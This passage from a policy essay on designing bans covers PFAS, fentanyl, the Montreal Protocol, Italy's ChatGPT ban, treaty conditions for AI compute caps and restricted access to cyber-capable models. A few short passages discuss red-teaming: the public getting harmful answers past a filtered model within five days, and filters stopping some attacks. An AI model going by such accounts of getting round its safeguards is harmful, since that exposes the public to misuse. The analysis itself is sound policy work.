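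Five and a half years is slow for one decision but very fast for 10,000 chemicals, given that the Stockholm Convention took 13 years to list PFOS, PFOA and PFHxS. In the meantime, the EU has continued to ban smaller groups. Générations Futures' *PFAS : les PFCA à chaîne longue (C9 à C21)* (2026) reports that the EU has added a group of PFAS with 9 to 21 carbon atoms to its list of persistent pollutants. Eight years earlier, Kotthoff and Bücking had named the nine-carbon member as a possible replacement for PFOA.

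The main drawback of banning a broad class is that the ban covers products people need. Manufacturers use PFAS in medical devices, computer chips and protective clothing, and replacing them in a raincoat is much easier than in a chip factory. The economic committee therefore supports exemptions where an immediate ban would do more harm than good, according to SpecialChem's *ECHA supports EU-wide restriction on PFAS* (2026). But a long list of exemptions gives companies many more categories to argue about.

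Enforcement may not keep up either. The European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026) found that a third of member states do not check compliance with existing PFAS restrictions under chemicals law.

AI will probably strengthen the case for broad definitions in chemicals law itself. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) describes a small American drug company that used AI to search for toxic molecules and had 40,000 candidates within hours. The software predicted that many were far more toxic than VX, one of the deadliest known nerve agents. The company had only predictions, not finished poisons, but there were too many candidates for any committee to list one by one.

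### Fentanyl and the move to other families

A class ban can also push trade into a different family of chemicals. Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid many times stronger than heroin, and chemists can alter its molecule in many places. Whenever a government banned one version, suppliers, often in China, offered another. On 1 May 2019 China banned the whole class by describing the changes a chemist might make to the basic structure.

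Direct shipments of finished fentanyl from China to the United States then fell sharply, and fewer new versions appeared. But Mexican criminal groups increasingly made fentanyl themselves with ingredients from China, and American deaths involving synthetic opioids other than methadone rose from about 36,000 in 2019 to about 74,000 in 2022. Other dealers turned to nitazenes, an unrelated group of opioids that a Swiss company developed in the 1950s but never sold as medicines. Some are stronger than fentanyl. In 2023, six of the seven synthetic opioids newly reported to the EU's drugs agency were nitazenes. In July 2025, China banned nitazenes as a class too.

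The timing does not prove that China's ban caused all this, because Mexican production was already growing before 2019, the pandemic disrupted both treatment and trade, and the United States had introduced its own class ban in 2018. Still, the ban defined the class by chemical structure, while buyers cared about the effect, so any other strong opioid would satisfy them.

Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act of 2016 defined the banned class by effect, making it illegal to supply almost anything that alters a person's mental state, with exemptions for alcohol, caffeine, medicines and a few others. A government review two years later found that shops had largely stopped selling such drugs openly, but that street dealers had taken over some of the trade. A broad enough definition can stop people from avoiding a ban by inventing substitutes, though some may still break the ban.

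### Checking the substitute first

Regulators can also ask what will replace a product before they ban it. Under REACH authorisation, a company that wants to keep using a listed chemical has to analyse the alternatives. California requires a similar analysis from makers of certain products that contain a chemical of concern. These studies can reveal a bad substitute early, but they are expensive for small companies, and a company that wants to keep its chemical has a reason to conclude that nothing else works. It would be better for the regulator to commission the study, or at least publish it so that makers of alternatives can respond.

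A stricter approach is to test the substitute itself. Since 1994, American companies have had to notify the EPA at least 90 days before selling a new substitute for an ozone-depleting chemical, and the agency can reject substitutes that pose a greater overall risk than others available. This prevents some mistakes, but a slow review keeps the old, dangerous product in use longer. It therefore makes sense to demand the most evidence for substitutes that closely resemble the banned product and less for those that work in a completely different way.

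The American programme also shows why approval should not be permanent. The EPA had accepted HFCs as replacements in the 1990s. When it tried to withdraw approval for many uses in 2015 because of their effect on the climate, manufacturers sued. A federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that the agency could not use this power to make companies replace HFCs if they had already stopped using ozone-depleting chemicals. Congress had to pass a new law in 2020 to phase HFCs down. A statute that allows substitutes should therefore give the regulator explicit power to reconsider them.

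### Switching is easier with AI

A factory may need years to replace a chemical, but a company that uses an AI model over the internet can sometimes switch to a competitor's model by changing a few lines of code. When the US government took Claude Fable 5 off the market in June 2026, Anthropic's later tests suggested that weaker models still on sale could find the same software flaws as Fable 5.

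People who lose access to a model can also download an open-weight one, whose weights the developer has published, or train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. If a government bans a specialised product, people may get the same result from a general one, as they did when they made sexualised images with Grok instead of a dedicated app. Sellers can relabel a tool that reads workers' moods as a "safety monitor" to fit an exemption in the EU's AI Act, or supply it from abroad.

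A less capable substitute can still be more dangerous if it has no safeguards. Suppose the filters on a company's model stop 80% of attempted attacks, so 20% of the possible harm gets through. After a ban, 70% of attackers give up and the other 30% switch to an open-weight model that is half as useful but has no filters. Each of them now does 50% of the possible harm instead of 20%, so k is 2.5 and s × k is 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75. The ban has removed 70% of the attackers but only 25% of the harm.

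### Italy's ChatGPT ban

The best-studied ban on an AI service is Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT. On 31 March, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) uses the sudden announcement as a natural experiment.

They collected the public activity of 8,193 programmers on GitHub, a site where people share and develop software. Of these, 1,786 were in Italy and the rest were in Austria or France, where ChatGPT was still available. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in Italy with the change in the other two countries so that events affecting all three cancel out.

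The headline result is that Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% over the first two working days of the ban. This result covers only programmers who listed a company or other organisation on their profile, and it counts only releases, which are finished versions of software. About 2.4% of these programmers published a release on an average day, and the ban lowered that figure by about 1.2 percentage points. The 50% estimate is very rough, because the published standard error implies a fall of anywhere from roughly a tenth to nine-tenths of normal output. Three broader measures of activity showed no significant change, and programmers who listed no organisation showed no significant change on any measure. By the third to fifth working days, the effect on releases was no longer significant.

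Kreitmeir and Raschky think the programmers recovered because they found ways around the block. Virtual private networks (VPNs) can make an Italian computer appear to be in another country. On the first working day, searches about them were about 52 percentage points higher on Google's scale than a prediction based on other EU countries. Over the week, the average increase was about 21 points. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that disguises where users are, rose by about 9%, while ordinary Tor use hardly changed.

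These figures cover all Italian internet users, so they do not show that the programmers in the study got around the block. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later study of the ban, notes that many companies forbid VPNs and Tor on work devices. It also found that less experienced programmers at first produced more without ChatGPT, which suggests that the ban did not make everyone less productive. *Beyond Code* (2025) covers only the first week of the ban, because users who get around a block make its effect look smaller than it is.

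Italians could use OpenAI's models even without a VPN. Microsoft's Bing search engine offered a chatbot built on one, and an Italian developer quickly launched PizzaGPT, a site that passed users' questions to OpenAI.

Kreitmeir and Raschky conclude that such bans are often ineffective, and this one was clearly ineffective at keeping Italians from using the technology. But the authority's aim was to make OpenAI comply with privacy law, and OpenAI restored the service four weeks later after adding an age check and giving users more information and a way to object to training on their data. A ban that people can easily avoid may still put pressure on a company that wants to operate legally in the country. It would be much less useful against a dangerous capability, because the few people determined to misuse the capability are the most likely to look for another way to get it.

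### Wording an AI ban to cover substitutes

Different substitutes need different wording, and each kind of wording has a cost:

| Likely substitute | Wording that would cover it | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | Ban the use, whichever model someone uses for it | Does little against people working in secret |
| Smaller model trained on a banned one's outputs | Presume that it has the banned capability until its developer shows otherwise | Makers of harmless models have to pay for tests |
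| General tool | Require safeguards against foreseeable misuse | Filters also block some lawful requests |
| Relabelled product | Define the practice by what the system does, whatever its seller calls it | May include products with a good purpose |
| Supplier abroad | Apply the ban to anyone who serves users in the country | Hard to enforce against companies with no local staff or assets |

The presumption in the second row is a form of read-across. Read-across is less reliable for AI than for chemicals, because a small model may copy a large one's style without learning its most dangerous skills. Developers should therefore be able to rebut the presumption with a test that a university or a small company can afford.

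Before banning a model, a regulator should also run the same tests on its likely substitutes. If a freely available model does nearly as well on every dangerous task, the ban will prevent little harm, however alarming the banned model's results are. The regulator should repeat the comparison regularly, since a ban that is useful today may achieve little once an open-weight model catches up.

### Weapons without a substitute

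Substitutes weaken a ban, but they also make people more willing to accept one. Governments agreed to give up CFCs partly because industry could offer alternatives. Similarly, Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear example of major powers accepting verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

This argument is based on three treaties. The major powers renounced biological weapons in 1972, but those weapons could also harm the side that used them, and nuclear weapons were a better deterrent. The 1967 treaty that kept nuclear weapons out of orbit restricted their deployment, not their development, and few military planners thought orbital weapons would be effective. The 1972 treaty on missile defences limited systems that did not yet work well, and the United States withdrew once they looked more promising.

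Their appendix lists about 40 arms control agreements, and some of those they do not discuss are harder tests of their claim. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and to let each other's inspectors watch. That fits the claim, since both could still hit the same targets with missiles from ships, submarines and aircraft. The Chemical Weapons Convention fits it too, because armies with nuclear weapons and accurate conventional ones had little need for nerve gas. But the convention also bans development and subjects the major powers to inspections that the appendix calls "intrusive". These treaties are therefore a precedent for verified limits on major powers, though not on a weapon those powers thought they needed.

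The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 comes closest to a counterexample. Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships, then the main measure of naval power, and scrapped or cancelled many of them. But they kept the rest, and the treaty had no inspections. Several of the countries then competed in building cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

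The claim is therefore consistent with these cases, but it is hard to disprove, because whenever a country gives up a weapon, someone can say afterwards that the weapon was not very powerful or that something else could replace it. Few military technologies have been both decisive and irreplaceable, so the lack of a precedent is also weak evidence that an agreement is impossible.

By this argument, narrow prohibitions on AI should be easier to agree on than broad ones. A nuclear power would give up little by promising to keep AI out of launch decisions, because its officers already make them. A limit on AI models' general ability would be much harder to accept, because economies and armies would have no substitute for it. Governments might accept such a limit more readily if they received something in return. Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss one possibility, in which a few countries or a single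 international body control the most advanced systems and give everyone else access to the benefits through supervised online services.

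## Exemptions, phase-out dates and conditions for lifting a ban

Factories need time to switch even to a good substitute, and some users have no substitute on the day a ban begins. Most bans therefore need phase-out dates and exemptions. A ban on an AI capability may also need conditions for lifting it, because safeguards could improve enough to make the capability safe to release.

### The Montreal Protocol's timetable for CFCs

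The Montreal Protocol limits the amount of CFCs each member can produce and consume in a year. It defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, and weights each chemical by the damage it does to the ozone layer. A government could therefore meet its limit by cutting the easiest uses first, such as spray cans, and leaving refrigerators until later.

The 1987 treaty began with a freeze and required a cut of only 50%. Its members then tightened the timetable twice within five years:

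| Timetable | Limits on CFCs |
|---|---|
| Developed countries, as agreed in 1987 | Freeze at the 1986 level from mid-1989, 20% cut from mid-1993, 50% cut from mid-1998 |
| Developed countries, as revised in 1990 | 50% cut from 1995, 85% from 1997, full phase-out from 2000 |
| Developed countries, as revised in 1992 | 75% cut from 1994, full phase-out from 1996 |
| Developing countries | Freeze at the 1995–97 average from mid-1999, 50% cut from 2005, 85% from 2007, full phase-out from 2010 |

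Under the original timetable, a developed country that consumed 10,000 tonnes in 1986 could have consumed 93,500 tonnes in total between 1994 and 2009. Apart from exemptions, the 1992 timetable allowed it 5,000 tonnes over the same period, about 95% less.

Members could tighten the dates this quickly because the treaty's adjustment rule lets them bring forward the dates for a chemical already on the list without a new treaty. They try to reach consensus, but a two-thirds vote is enough if it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest. The change then binds every member, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical takes a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

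### What brought in producers and reluctant countries

*The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024), from the Stimson Center, an American think tank, credits a mixture of penalties and incentives. Under the main penalty, members had to stop selling CFCs, and goods made with them, to countries outside the treaty. Only about 15 companies made these chemicals, so countries that stayed out risked losing their suppliers, and producers based there could lose customers.

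American industry resisted controls at first, but resisted less once companies decided that controls were inevitable and saw that they could make money from alternatives.

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries later phase-out dates and help with their costs. Since 1990, richer members have paid into a Multilateral Fund, which covers the extra cost of complying, such as the cost of converting a refrigerator factory. Contributions had reached $5 billion by November 2023. Seven developing and seven developed countries run the fund, and decisions need a majority of each group, so neither donors nor recipients can control it alone. The fund helped to persuade China to join. India also worried about depending on foreign technology, and the 1990 changes to the treaty committed members to transferring the best available substitutes quickly.

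Nobody can say how much each feature contributed, because most of them arrived within about three years. The trade limits would probably have achieved much less if hundreds of companies had made CFCs. An AI agreement could have similar leverage, since few companies make the most advanced chips or train frontier models.

### Essential and critical uses

The Protocol let members keep making small amounts of CFCs for essential uses after the phase-out. Under a test they adopted in 1992, a use had to be necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and it had to have no acceptable alternative that was technically and economically feasible. The main use that qualified was asthma inhalers, which needed years of testing before companies could change the propellant. This exemption worked well because it covered a narrow product and shrank as new inhalers reached patients.

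The test for exempting methyl bromide, a gas that kills pests in soil, was looser. Developed countries had to phase it out by 2005, but farmers could qualify for a "critical use" exemption if losing it would cause significant market disruption and they had no feasible alternative. American strawberry and tomato growers argued that they met this test. The United States could make or import 30% of its 1991 amount in 2004, and its exemption allowed the same percentage in 2005, the first year of the ban. Growers could also draw on old stocks.

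The exemption eventually shrank because members had to approve the amounts each year, and the United States stopped asking for one after 2016. A separate exemption for treating traded goods against pests has no cap or end date, and it now accounts for most of the remaining use. Annual approval and a cap seem to have mattered more than the wording of the test.

### Stockholm exemptions that expire

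Under the Stockholm Convention, a country that wants to use a specific exemption must register for it. The exemption ends five years after the listing takes effect, unless the listing sets another date or the Conference of the Parties extends it. Once no country is registered for an exemption, new registrations are no longer allowed.

In practice the dates can be much later. In spring 2025 the conference listed medium-chain chlorinated paraffins and long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids (a group of PFAS), both with exemptions. Allan, Calabretta and Dubrova (2024), in *Summary of the 20th Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee*, record what the treaty's expert committee had recommended:

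| Chemical | Use | Recommended end date |
|---|---|---|
| Medium-chain chlorinated paraffins | Some PVC products, sealants, coatings and aerospace tape | Five years after the listing takes effect |
| Medium-chain chlorinated paraffins | Heavy-duty metalworking fluids at sites that collect the used fluid | 2036 |
| Medium-chain chlorinated paraffins | Spare parts for cars, medical devices, aircraft and weapons | End of the product's life or 2041, whichever is sooner |
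| Long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids | Replacement semiconductors | Five years after the listing takes effect |
| Long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids | Replacement semiconductors for engine-powered ships and for vehicles no longer in mass production | End of the product's life or 2041, whichever is sooner |

The exemptions for spare parts are easy to defend, since scrapping a working ambulance over one component would be wasteful. The metalworking exemption is much broader. It covers eleven kinds of application, including cars, defence, farm machinery, power generation, and oil and gas, which together make up a large part of heavy industry.

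The same meeting showed how exemptions favour countries that can document their needs. China submitted papers on chlorpyrifos, and the committee recommended exemptions for several of the crops China had named. Sierra Leone's member wanted an exemption for maize but was still waiting for details from his ministry. The Kenyan member asked how countries without the capacity to produce such evidence were expected to supply it. The committee left maize out after a smaller group concluded that affordable alternatives existed. That conclusion may be correct, but a country with few scientists would have struggled to gather evidence against it.

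Governments can also overrule the experts. Figuière, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Data Requirements for Implementing the “Essential-Use” Concept in Chemical Legislation*, examined every listing up to November 2023. The committee had advised against exempting PFOA in photographic coatings and certain filter membranes, because industry was already phasing it out of both. But the conference exempted both uses for a limited time, after some countries insisted that their manufacturers had no alternative. It also granted exemptions for three uses that the committee had never assessed.

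### The EU's essential-use test

The European Commission has proposed a stricter approach for the most harmful chemicals. Under its 2024 guidance, a use is essential only if the product needs the chemical to work, the use is necessary for health and safety or critical for society, and no safer alternative performs well enough.

Exemptions currently rarely address all three questions. Figuière and colleagues found that none of the 48 exemptions recommended by the Stockholm committee did, and that nine of 184 did under REACH. Of the 48 Stockholm exemptions, 28 cited a lack of alternatives and only six cited health and safety.

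To apply the test, a regulator needs to know what the chemical does in each specific product, what service that product provides, and how safe and effective the alternatives are. Figuière and colleagues tried this with the EU's restriction on microplastics. Some uses were easy to judge. For example, microplastics gave certain shower gels a milky look, which does not help them clean. But the official file had a single category for "paints and coatings", which covered both road markings and decorative paint, so the researchers could not judge that category. The file also had little information on whether the alternatives were safer.

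The researchers reached a conclusion on 19 of the 23 uses they assessed, and infer that regulators already collect most of the data needed for such assessments. They applied the criteria themselves, and several had earlier argued for using the essential-use idea more widely, so companies would probably contest some of their conclusions.

The test requires close scrutiny of the lost benefit (V in the comparison rule) but doesn't consider how much harm a particular use does. That makes sense for a chemical that lasts for centuries, because nobody can predict where it will end up. It makes less sense where exposure is easy to measure and control, since the test could forbid a trivial but harmless use.

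### Who would need an exemption from an AI ban

If a government banned AI models that can break into well-defended computer systems or design dangerous viruses, safety researchers would still need such models to test whether safeguards work. Security teams would want them to find flaws before attackers do, and vaccine developers would want them to study how a virus might change.

The research exemption is the easiest to abuse, because almost any AI company can describe its work as safety research. A developer could train a banned model, test it for years and use it internally while calling it all an evaluation. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses a similar problem by limiting each member to one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total for research, medicine or protection. The member must make most of them at a single small facility that inspectors can visit. An AI law could similarly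 license a few secure sites and forbid moving a model's weights out of them.

Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos models is the best working example for defenders. This is company policy, not an exemption from a ban, but it raises the same problem of giving a dangerous tool to the right people. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write working attack code for a known Windows flaw. When Fable, the filtered version for the general public, launched in June, it passed queries on some sensitive topics to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

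Security teams can apply for fewer restrictions at one of three levels, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes:

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised mock attacks, building attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
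| Specialized Access | Authorised mock attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, after a review with the US government | 25 | None |

Applicants must prove their identity and describe their work. At the upper two levels, organisations must also confirm that they carry out background checks and control the devices people use. An organisation that exceeds its user limit loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. Approval covers only an organisation's own systems, and the organisation needs separate permission to serve customers.

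Anthropic normally stores what approved users do so that it can look for misuse. But some organisations are already exempt from data storage, and this exemption covers their internal use of the programme. This protects confidential work but removes the record an investigator would need. A legal exemption could require these users to keep encrypted logs that an auditor can open if something goes wrong.

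### How exemptions grow

Access to Mythos widened quickly during 2026:

| Date | Who gained access |
|---|---|
| April | About 50 organisations that maintain important software |
| June | About 150 more, in over 15 countries |
| August | Business customers of a code-scanning service that runs on Mythos |
| October | Security teams and individual researchers who pass the checks |
| By November | Approved biomedical researchers, through a separate programme |

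Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives a good reason for this. The company expected rivals to have similar models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards, so defenders had little time to repair their software. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. An exemption for that many users would be hard to distinguish from ordinary sale with an identity check.

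The risk from an exemption grows with the number of organisations it covers. Suppose each approved organisation has a 0.1% chance per year of misusing its access or having it stolen, independently of the others. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one incident in a year is about 5%. With 200 it is 18%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%. The real risk per organisation is unknown and probably rises as the programme admits smaller ones with weaker security. Society may be able to tolerate occasional cyberattacks if defenders gain enough from the exemption. But if a model could help design a pandemic virus, one incident could be a catastrophe, so an exemption for vaccine developers would have to cover very few organisations.

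Giving people a model's results without access to the model is a useful way to limit the danger. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that customers of the scanning service receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but cannot ask Mythos to write an attack. They can scan only code they own, which matters because a list of flaws in someone else's software would be valuable to a criminal. The same approach could let a vaccine developer receive a candidate vaccine without being able to ask for a more infectious virus.

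The methyl bromide exemption suggests also setting a yearly limit on the whole exemption, in addition to limits on each user. For AI, that could be a maximum number of approved people or a total amount of computing. Officials would have to justify any increase in public. Without a total limit, they could approve thousands of reasonable applications one at a time and never decide whether the ban should still exist.

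### Finke's conditions for relaxing an AI limit

Proposals to restrict AI development usually contain a lot of detail about the restrictions but very little about when they should end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) addresses this for a treaty that caps the computing power used to train a model. It assumes that China and the NATO countries sign, that some weaker AI powers do not, and that members cannot switch off each other's chips.

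Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear weapons, warships, missile defences, biological weapons, climate change and the ozone layer. None of them sets conditions for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly cover how a dissatisfied member can leave. Several arms treaties allow withdrawal after "extraordinary events" that threaten a country's supreme interests. The United States used such a clause to leave the missile defence treaty in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many members still do not recognise the withdrawal.

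The study grades seven possible conditions on four criteria. Accuracy is how well a condition tracks whether AI has become safe to develop, and verifiability is how clearly members can tell whether it has been met. Sovereignty is how much freedom a country keeps, and precedent is how well similar conditions have worked before.

| Option | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
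| No condition for relaxing the limit | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Let a new body write the conditions later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

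These grades are one researcher's judgement, and the precedent for having no condition is "low" in the study's text but "medium" in its table. The reasons behind the grades are more useful. For example, a rule based on incidents would give anyone who wanted to keep the limit a reason to cause one. A period without incidents while models are weak is also little evidence about stronger models. If a global project needed a particular country to take part, that country could keep the limit in place by refusing.

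Finke ranks accuracy as the most important criterion, which favours preparedness. Preparedness covers both research on making AI safe and society's ability to cope with attacks and job losses. But nobody knows how to write it as a condition. One candidate is to require that a model withstand every attempt to get harmful answers from it. In one trial, testers spent about 3,000 hours on a filtered model, and none of them got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the test was opened to the public, several people succeeded within five days. The result of such a test therefore depends heavily on who takes part and for how long.

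The recommended cap would apply immediately and last five years, while a new organisation worked out conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. Members would have to approve these conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A member could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. The notice period is meant to let members stay ahead if a country outside the treaty starts to catch up.

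This is a sensible plan for getting governments to sign, but letting the cap expire by default is risky. A country that wanted the cap to end could reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension. Companies that expected this could spend the five years preparing for a rapid expansion, as Finke acknowledges when discussing fixed time limits.

Better training methods would also weaken a fixed cap. If the computing power needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, which is Barnett's low estimate, five years of progress would have the same effect as raising the cap 243-fold. Progress might be slower under a cap, because researchers need computing power for experiments. Still, the treaty would need something like the Montreal Protocol's adjustment rule, so that members could lower the cap without negotiating a new treaty.

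### Why chemical bans rarely have a planned end

Most chemical bans have no conditions for lifting them. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover by around the middle of this century, but the Montreal Protocol has no plan to bring back CFCs when it does. A tonne of CFC-12 will be just as destructive then as it was in 1987, so the harm prevented in the comparison rule stays high, while the lost benefit V falls because industry will have even less need for it.

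AI safeguards may improve, which would reduce the harm that a ban prevents. The benefits lost to a ban may also grow, since a more capable model could do more for medicine or science. Both changes would make a permanent ban harder to justify for a capability with valuable uses, but not for one such as making sexual images of people without their consent, which better technology does not make more acceptable.

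A limit in the treaty can expire unless members renew it, but if the harm would be irreversible, the limit should stay in place until members vote to relax it. They should vote at least every two or three years so that they keep reviewing the evidence. A voting rule like the Montreal Protocol's could require a majority of the countries with frontier developers and a majority of the others, so that neither group could lift the limit alone.

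## Detecting and punishing breaches

Most bans rely heavily on companies and governments to report on themselves. Self-reporting can reveal honest mistakes, but someone who deliberately makes a banned product will leave it out of the report. The Montreal Protocol's members learned of its worst known breach because scientists could check the reports against measurements of the atmosphere.

### CFC-11 that should not have existed

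CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. According to governments' reports under the Montreal Protocol, production had ended by the start of 2010. Old foam and cooling equipment still leaked the gas, but scientists expected its concentration in the air to fall faster once production stopped. By 2013 it was falling more slowly instead. In May 2018, *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues) reported that emissions had risen. CIRES, a research institute in Colorado, calls this the treaty's first known substantive violation.

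The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and a second research network measure CFC-11 at 13 remote sites around the world. Scientists can work out emissions from these readings by subtracting the actual fall in the total from the fall expected with no emissions. In round numbers, the atmosphere holds 5 million tonnes of CFC-11, and about 2% of it, or 100,000 tonnes, breaks down each year. If the total falls by only 50,000 tonnes in a year, about 50,000 tonnes must have entered the air.

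NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021) gives the following estimates, with a margin of one standard deviation:

| Period | Global emissions, tonnes a year | Eastern China, tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56,000 ± 10,000 | 7,200 ± 1,500 |
| From 2014 to 2017 or 2018 | 70,000 ± 10,000 | 15,000 ± 4,000 |
| 2019 | 52,000 ± 10,000 | 5,000 ± 1,000 |

Estimates of global CFC-11 emissions are uncertain partly because scientists don't know exactly how long the gas lasts in the air. This affects every year in a similar way, so it largely cancels out when they compare periods. They put the rise at 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 7,000.

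The breach was probably larger than that, because leaks from old foam should have been shrinking. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) estimates that emissions from 2014 to 2018 were 17,000 to 37,000 tonnes a year above the expected level. Foam traps much of the gas used to make it, so the paper's estimate of illegal production is higher, at 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year between 2013 and 2018.

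### Tracing the gas to eastern China

Measurements from the remote sites could show that CFC-11 was being released, probably in eastern Asia, but not who was responsible. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, bought chemical samples online and spoke to executives at Chinese foam companies. Its report *Blowing It* (2018) presented evidence that 18 companies in ten provinces were using CFC-11 and that the practice was common across the industry.

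Yang (2024), in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*, recounts the group's explanation that two other policies had made CFC-11 attractive again. In 2012 China tightened its fire and energy standards for buildings. In 2013 it began phasing out HCFC-141b, which many foam makers had adopted in place of CFC-11, and prices rose. Restricting the substitute may therefore have pushed some companies back to CFC-11.

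China's delegation called the accusations baseless. It told other governments that its officials had followed up on 19 companies and found no evidence against nine, while nine more were still under investigation and one was awaiting test results.

Air measurements soon supported the main accusation. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) traced polluted air to its source using wind models and frequent readings from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. They found that emissions from eastern China were 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with most of the increase around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This explained at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. Nobody has located the rest, because much of the world has no suitable station nearby.

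### The crackdown

The *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (UNEP, 2019) gives China's own account of its response. In July 2018 officials demolished two underground CFC-11 factories, one of them behind a seafood processing workshop. They destroyed a third in May 2019. Between August and October 2018 they inspected 1,172 companies and fined six a total of 1.4 million yuan, or about $200,000.

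China also began to monitor carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11, which only 16 Chinese companies made as a by-product. From June 2019, the environment ministry kept supervisors at these companies every day and required meters that recorded how much they produced. Ten makers of a legal refrigerant set up a hotline with rewards of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan for informants.

Global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes (±6,000) between 2018 and 2019. Eastern China accounted for roughly 60% (±30 percentage points) of the fall from the peak years. Montzka and colleagues think enforcement in China and elsewhere probably explains the drop, which came before the pandemic. However, measurements of related gases suggest that production in eastern China was already declining during 2017 and 2018, so some producers may have stopped before the discovery became public.

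By 2020, the breach had added 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes to the gas stored in foam, and this illegal gas will keep leaking for years. If emissions stay down, though, the breach should add less than 2.5% to the chlorine in the atmosphere and will not delay the ozone layer's recovery much.

The punishments were mild. Yang concludes that China's fast action and detailed reports helped it avoid any formal finding of responsibility or penalty under the treaty. The company in China's first prosecution paid a 700,000 yuan fine and lost 1.4 million yuan in profits, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *China's first prosecution for rogue ozone killer gases*. China substantially raised its penalties in 2024.

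### Why independent measurement made the difference

Inspectors had been finding illegal CFC-11 for years without realising how much there was, and the small amounts they seized made the crime look minor. China Daily reported that officials seized 84 tonnes in 14 cases between 2010 and mid-2018. The illegal factories they found in 2018 and 2019 held another 43 tonnes, less than 1% of the annual rise in eastern China's emissions.

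Yang explains that Chinese regulators had focused on about 50 licensed producers. The illegal CFC-11 was going to many small foam makers, which bought it already blended with other ingredients. Regulators had not expected anyone to use CFC-11 again, so they lacked the equipment and procedures to test for it.

The air stations did not depend on anyone's honesty or permission. China, for example, could not have switched off a station in Japan. The same stations later showed that emissions had fallen, which was much better evidence of success than the number of factories China had inspected.

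But air monitoring can't always show where emissions come from or whether they are illegal. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* reports that emissions of that chemical rose by about 3,000 tonnes a year while reported production fell. Scientists could not locate the source because the regions they could monitor well produced only about 30% of the world's emissions. The rise may not have been illegal, because old appliances release the gas when people scrap them.

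The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, says a monitoring station should ideally be within 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres of the source. Slides from the Ozone Secretariat (2026) list priority locations for new monitoring, including southern Asia, South-East Asia, southern Africa, the Middle East and parts of South America. Governments approved $400,000 in 2024 to assess possible sites. It is surprising that they have not moved faster, since a few more stations would cost very little compared with the damage from another undetected breach.

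### Smuggled refrigerants in the EU

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are harder to police because they are still legal in limited amounts. The EU gives importers and producers yearly quotas, which it has been cutting since 2015. After a large cut in 2018, prices rose several-fold and smuggling became very profitable. Some smugglers hid cylinders in vans, while others declared that shipments were only passing through the EU and then sold them there.

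*Doors Wide Open*, a 2019 report by the campaign group that investigated China's foam makers, estimated that illegal imports in 2018 had the warming effect of 16.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about 16% of the legal quota. It compared trade records with what companies had reported, but gaps between the two can also come from errors or different ways of counting. Some industry estimates were about twice as high. Companies that hold quotas have a reason to stress the problem because they lose sales to smugglers, but they also know the market well.

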